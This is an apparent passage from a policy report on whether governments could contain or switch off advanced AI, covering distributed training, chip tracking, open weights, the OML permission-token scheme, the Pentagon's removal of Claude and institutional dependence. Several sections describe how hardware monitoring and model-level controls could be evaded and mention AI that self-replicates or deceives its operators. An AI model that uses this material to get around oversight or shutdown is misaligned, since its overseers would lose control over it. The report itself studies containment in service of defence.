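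Many rules are based on the assumption that dangerous training is large and happens in few places. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B used. A volunteer project could eventually pass that threshold without any participant owning a cluster large enough to justify inspection. Ansari notes that software can identify AI training in a cooperative cloud with 95 percent accuracy, but less accurately when the work is spread over several providers.

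Current projects are less decentralised than they sound. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to include in each round. A government could have approached either, although a project that expected this could presumably have made other arrangements. Pluralis-8B has a different safeguard: no participant ever held all the weights, so none could run the model alone. But this also means no single participant could hand over the whole model or confirm that it had been deleted.

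Distributed training is a smaller problem for containment than releasing model weights. It might let a group train a dangerous model unnoticed some years from now, while anyone with a few GPUs can already run the strongest open-weight models.

### How the window could close

In August 2026, *The Closing Window* brought these concerns together. In it, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He imagines an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computation, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the ban. People could keep using existing models.

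He then lists 15 developments that would make this harder and rates how reversible each would be.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; entirely new methods; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of an AI that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; social dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
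| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The developments reinforce one another. More efficient training, for instance, makes every untracked chip more useful.

Barnett makes a fairly strong argument that the absolute amount of AI computing power outside large data centres also matters, even though most of it is inside them. Epoch AI put the world's total at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. If governments lost track of 1 percent, that would be 157,000, more than the 100,000 GPUs that Barnett gives as the upper figure for training a frontier model. The owners would still need distributed training to use these chips together. The problem may also shrink over time if governments can track new chips, because old ones soon become a small share of the total.

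It is much less certain when control through hardware would stop working. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He suggests that hardware control would become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model. If training such a model initially took 100,000 GPUs, and we ignore the differences between types of GPU, the requirement would fall to one GPU in less than three years at the fastest rate but more than ten at the slowest. Governments could redesign chips and negotiate treaties in ten years, but probably not in three.

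His claim that a released model can't be contained is the strongest, because it depends only on how easily files can be copied. His claim about a model its developer keeps private is weaker, because it depends on how hard it is to prove to a rival state that the model has been deleted. Monitoring the developer's machines would still make secret use much harder, and he recommends it.

Barnett's argument also depends heavily on what counts as "catastrophically dangerous". He applies the phrase to models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build a model that would, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model qualifies. That is hard to confirm under such a broad definition, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can modify. If one already qualifies, governments would have to monitor small clusters too, and the relatively cheap agreement he describes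 would no longer be enough.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable for cheap measures such as keeping records of chips, but harder to justify for restrictions on research, which could involve tracking scientists and regularly interviewing them about their work. He also recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would make AI easier to monitor but would also give those companies more power.

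### Decentralisation as a safeguard

Supporters of open models see that concentration as a danger in itself. The industry letter argues that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Relying on a few of them creates single points of failure and lets a few providers control critical technology.

The June suspension of Fable 5, which cut off security researchers along with everyone else, is good evidence for this view. A hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected, but so would a criminal, because a downloaded model keeps running whether or not the shutdown is justified.

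Decentralisation protects against the abuse or failure of central control, but it is a weakness when the AI system itself is the danger. Which matters more depends on what the model can do. An unwanted shutdown is the more likely harm for a model that summarises support calls, but if a model can break into banks unaided, losing the ability to stop it is probably worse.

The letter also argues that openness improves security because more people can find and fix flaws, as with open-source software. This is partly true, since outside researchers can run tests on open weights that a closed model's owner might not allow. But weights are much harder to read than source code, and the House committees found that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A fix also helps only those who install it, and someone misusing a model has no reason to install one that restores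 its safeguards.

Open weights also spread power less widely than the letter implies. They let many people use a model, but a few well-funded companies still train the strongest ones, and those in China often have state support. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, a flaw in it affects all of them even though they share no server. Distributed training could also spread the power to create models, but it is still far behind. If the main worry is that one party controls the switch, threshold control addresses that while keeping the switch.

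### OML and permission for every use

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, try to combine open distribution with control by the owner. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own machine, but would need the owner's permission for each question:

1. The user's software turns the question into a short code and sends the code to the owner.
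2. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key to produce a permission token that works only for that question.
3. The user gives the model both the question and the token.
4. With a valid token the model answers normally, and without one its answers are much worse.

In principle, this would put a dead-man's switch inside the model. If the owner stopped issuing tokens, every copy would become nearly useless, wherever it was and whatever chips it ran on.

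Users of an open-weight model have the whole model and can alter it. Cheng and colleagues show that a simple check placed in front of the model would fail because a user could remove it. The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would be about as hard as retraining the model. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works, can be applied to such models, which nobody can yet do for a large model.

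They also prove that no version can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions, because authorised answers can be used to train a copy. The number of answers that would be enough grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the error the copier will accept. If the copier accepts twice the error, about a quarter as many answers are enough. An owner who wants to prevent copying must therefore limit how much each customer uses the model, which is a commercial drawback.

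Cheng and colleagues have built a much more modest version, OML 1.0. It hides fingerprints in the model so that its owner can recognise a copy, and relies on financial penalties for users who break the rules. They call this "next-day security" because it catches violations afterwards. That may be enough to collect licence fees from businesses, but it would not stop an escaped agent or a criminal, who would have no deposit to lose. Cheng and colleagues expect the full design to need years of research, and compare it to homomorphic encryption, which took decades to become practical.

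Even a perfect version of OML would have drawbacks for containment. If the code sent to the owner hides the question to protect the user's privacy, the owner can control who uses the model and how often, but not what they use it for. Whoever holds the secret key could also cut off every user at once, which is the concentration of power that supporters of open weights want to avoid. And because OML has to be built into a model before release, it cannot control the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

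## Removing AI from institutions that depend on it

A customer can stop using a hosted model without tracking down copies of its weights. Closing an account or blocking a network address takes minutes, but doing the model's work some other way is harder. The US government ran into this problem in 2026, when it set out to remove Anthropic's Claude from its own systems while the armed forces were using it in a war.

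### Why the Pentagon ordered Claude out

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops. Palantir, a data-analysis company, helped build Maven, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Claude was deeply integrated into the system.

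Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to demand that AI suppliers permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

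On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic immediately, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

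These orders were hard to reconcile. Hegseth had called Claude a significant risk to national security, yet he required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Days before issuing the orders, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act against the company, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

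### Seven months to replace one supplier

On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product from their systems by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). In early March, an investor in defence start-ups said ten of his firm's companies had already backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

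Counted from March 6, the 180 days ran out on September 2. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said work on Maven had moved "months ago". Unless the department had extended its deadline, it missed it by up to four weeks, and the whole job took nearly seven months. That is surprisingly close to the six months DoorDash gave House investigators as its estimate for replacing one deeply embedded Chinese model.

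Other AI models replaced Claude. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to put ChatGPT into classified military systems, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the rushed agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). By September, Maven's users had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael claimed that the users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

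In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar and Michael both have an interest in this being true, since Palantir sells the platform and Michael oversaw the change. Nobody has published measurements of what the armed forces lost or gained. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on those systems, which don't let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email.

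The Pentagon could have blocked Claude on February 27 and accepted the consequences. The seven months measure how long it took to stop using Claude without giving up the work it did, which is the figure that matters to a dependent institution.

Dependence may partly explain why the department kept running Claude, but officials may also not have considered it very dangerous. They objected to Anthropic's terms, and a supplier that might refuse some future task is a less urgent problem than an agent breaking into hospitals. A department facing such an agent would probably have moved faster and tolerated more disruption.

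### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the government had used two different statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order to other agencies. On August 27 she ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She did not order the Pentagon to resume using Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use unrelated powers to punish the supplier for refusing.

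The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work.

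Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". A kill switch requires that a supplier be able to restrict or withdraw its model, but that ability looks like a threat to a customer that depends on the model. Institutions with the most to lose from a shutdown therefore have a reason to demand AI that its developer cannot interrupt, which would make containment harder.

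On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018. A victory would help Anthropic's reputation and its business with contractors, but it probably wouldn't bring Claude back to Maven, since even Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

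### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The Pentagon had months to prepare, but an accident two years earlier gives some idea of what happens when widely used software stops without notice. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Windows machines that installed the update crashed and could not restart normally.

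CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but crashed machines often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, and those with encrypted disks needed a recovery key first.

Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, so the failure hit airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centres at once. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurer specialising in cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruption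 at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe, though CrowdStrike disputed their methods.

CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by July 25, and about 99 percent by July 29. If the 97 percent figure also held for the machines that had crashed, roughly 250,000 of them were still down after six days.

The failure is good evidence that one supplier can stop essential services in many countries within minutes, and that the effects can far outlast their cause. It also shows that the share of machines affected is a poor guide to the damage. An estimate of the damage from switching off a model would need to be based mainly on which services call it, rather than on how many customers it has.

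An AI shutdown could be less harmful than the CrowdStrike outage in one respect and more harmful in others. Falcon's failure took down whole computers, including the booking systems and patient records on them. If an AI supplier closed its service, those computers would still work and staff could still open the records. But recovery from the outage meant restarting the same machines with the same software, whereas an institution that had lost an AI model for good would have to find a replacement or redesign the work. Staff in 2024 also still knew how to write a boarding pass or a drug chart by hand, and staff who had long relied on AI might not have the equivalent skills.

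### How far essential services rely on AI

Surveys cover how many institutions use AI far more often than what would happen if it stopped. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 federal agencies. The agencies listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which writes text or code, rose from 32 to 282.

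The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in November 2024 that 75 percent of the financial firms they surveyed were using AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17 percent two years earlier. A US health department survey found that 71 percent of hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient-record systems in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. Such software estimates, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate.

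Most of this isn't yet dependence, in the sense that stopping would cause serious harm or cost. The British firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low in importance and only 16 percent as high, and they reported that 2 percent made decisions with no human involvement. An insurer that lost a tool for summarising documents would work more slowly for a while. But all these figures describe 2024, before agents were common, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that by early 2026 some institutions had become much more dependent on AI.

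Institutions may not know how much they depend on AI. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, says large companies can't always tell when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. A company in that position can't list what would fail in a shutdown, so it would discover its dependence during the emergency.

### How dependence disarms a switch

The argument that dependence disarms an off-switch starts from its cost. Suppose a system has probability *p* of causing harm *H* if it keeps running, and stopping it costs *C*. Ignoring everything else, stopping is worthwhile only if

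pH > C, or p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the strength of evidence a decision-maker needs before acting. The invented figures below show how this threshold can change while the danger stays the same.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Harm that the decision-maker counts | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is new and few services use it | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Many services depend on it | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
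| Many services depend on it, and its owner decides | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | 80% |
| Many services depend on it, but they have tested fallbacks | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | 5% |

In the third row, the owner would bear the whole cost of a shutdown but only a quarter of the harm, because most of the victims are other people. It would therefore be rational for the owner to keep the system running long after the evidence should have persuaded a government to stop it. The owner could also pay lawyers and lobbyists to fight a shutdown. Anthropic sued within days of the Pentagon's designation, telling the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side. Judge Lin agreed with much of Anthropic's case, so this kind of resistance can be entirely justified, but a government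 trying to stop a dangerous system would face it too.

Removing AI is also harder when people have lost the skills to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the result holds, a hospital that switched off its AI after a few months would provide worse care than it did before buying it.

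Stopping a system also doesn't undo what others have already done with its output. A bank may have lent money based on an AI's credit assessments, and engineers may have built new software on code it wrote. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such effects can spread between services that depend on each other and feed back. For instance, if a failure disrupts communications, repair crews can't coordinate, and the communications stay down longer. They stress that these cascades aren't automatic, since spare capacity and emergency procedures can interrupt them.

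Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do nearly all of this more cheaply, that need weakens, and so does the influence it gave ordinary people. This might resemble what happens in states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers.

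Institutions can come to depend on AI without any AI rebelling, through steps that may each look sensible to whoever takes them. A company that refuses to replace its staff with AI loses customers to one that does, and a country that holds back fears falling behind its rivals. Losing human control in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, because companies enriched by AI can pay for political influence and shape public opinion. An off-switch is of little use against this process because there may never be an incident that justifies using it.

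This is the most far-reaching and most speculative version of the dependence argument. It assumes that AI becomes better than people at nearly everything that gives them bargaining power, and that voters don't use their remaining power in time. People who lose their jobs may well object long before they lose their political influence. But the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, as the Pentagon's anxiety about keeping up with the best models shows.

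Sienicki and Sienicki define the end point more carefully. They count permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, on a level with extinction, only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegating work to AI doesn't establish that, because people may still have the right to take decisions back, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. They ask whether delegation can be reversed in practice, since a formal right to withdraw is of little use to an organisation whose staff no longer know how to work without AI. This is a better test than the number of AI systems in use, and an institution can apply it to itself.

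### Substitutes, partial shutdowns and drills

The simplest reply to the dependence argument is that rival models can take over. The removal of Claude supports this. A military that was using Claude in combat operations replaced it within a year, apparently without a major failure. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind.

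Competition also affects who resists a model's removal, because a government that withdraws one model will usually have help from that model's competitors. Anthropic stood to lose from its removal, but OpenAI stood to gain and had a replacement deal within hours.

If one supplier shuts down, the others may not have enough spare capacity to replace it. Losing a supplier with 10 percent of the market would give the others about 11 percent more work. Losing one with 40 percent would give them 67 percent more, and accelerators are hard to get at short notice. The errors on Anthropic's older models after the June suspension of Fable 5 may have been a small example of this, though the evidence is weak. Separate suppliers may also share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look independent can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure. An institution with contracts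 for two models has less protection than it thinks if both run in the same cloud company's data centres.

Another reply is that a shutdown can be partial. Bhargava told TechTarget that the lawmakers behind the AI Kill Switch Act want a response proportionate to the harm, with a complete shutdown available if the risk is catastrophic. Some companies already ask AI suppliers to write such controls into their contracts. A hospital could, for example, stop an agent from ordering drugs but let it keep drafting letters. A partial shutdown lowers *C*, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence. It works poorly when the dangerous function is also the essential one. It is also risky if the system is deceiving its operators, because they must judge which functions are safe to leave on.

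Governments can also require backups and rehearsals before an emergency, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow. European financial law already goes further. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. The law covers AI services, and regulators could copy it for hospitals or power companies.

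Keeping human skills alive costs more, because institutions must pay people to practise work that a machine does better. They sometimes decide that this is worthwhile. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem obsolete, and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. The Navy could still find people and textbooks to teach it. A skill that people never had, such as supervising a process that AI designed and has always run, would be much harder to teach.

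A commercial company has less reason than a navy to make such preparations. Keeping enough trained staff to work without AI makes its costs higher than its competitors' every year, and the benefit arrives only in a crisis that may never come. The best argument for making backups compulsory in critical services is that a rule binding every company puts none at a competitive disadvantage.

### One model, or all of them

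Most of the reassuring evidence concerns withdrawing a single supplier's models. Some emergencies would require withdrawing more than one supplier's models, for instance if governments found the same dangerous behaviour in every leading model or agreed to an international halt.

| | CrowdStrike failure | Removal of Claude by the Pentagon | Halt to all advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | About six months | Possibly hours |
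| What institutions lose | Whole computers | One supplier's models | Every advanced model |
| What fills the gap | Paper and spare machines | ChatGPT and Grok | People, ordinary software and perhaps older AI |
| Who gains from a quick stop | Nobody | Rival AI companies | No AI company |
| Recovery | Mostly within ten days, with the same software | Nearly seven months, with different models | Unknown |

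Replacing Claude with ChatGPT left the Pentagon as dependent on AI as before, and perhaps more so, because it was also extending chatbots to more of its staff. Michael's remedy of using several suppliers protects the department against a contract dispute or a company's bankruptcy, but it does not prepare analysts to work without AI. The European rules have a similar gap, since a bank can meet them with a well-tested plan to switch AI suppliers.

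A general halt would also unite the opposition. Every AI company, the cloud companies that host them and the businesses built on them would lose revenue, and there would be no competitor to take over the work. States would fear that their rivals were cheating. In the earlier formula, *C* would be far higher than for any single model. *H* might be higher too, but it would be harder to demonstrate in advance than the cancelled flights and closed clinics.

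However, such a halt could leave some AI running. Hospital programs that read scans and bank fraud detectors are mostly small, specialised systems that pose little danger of acting on their own. Governments could also keep older general-purpose models available for institutions to fall back on, as Anthropic's customers did with Opus 4.8 in June. How disruptive a halt would be therefore depends heavily on which systems officials switch off, and on whether institutions have kept their essential work on those left running.

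An institution could prepare for this by deciding now which of its services may use the newest models, and by running critical services on an older model or without AI for a week each year. A week-long test would reveal much more than a five-minute drill because staff couldn't just postpone their work and would have to find another way to do it. The test would also let officials measure *C* before an emergency. At present they would have to guess it during one, relying mostly on suppliers' estimates.
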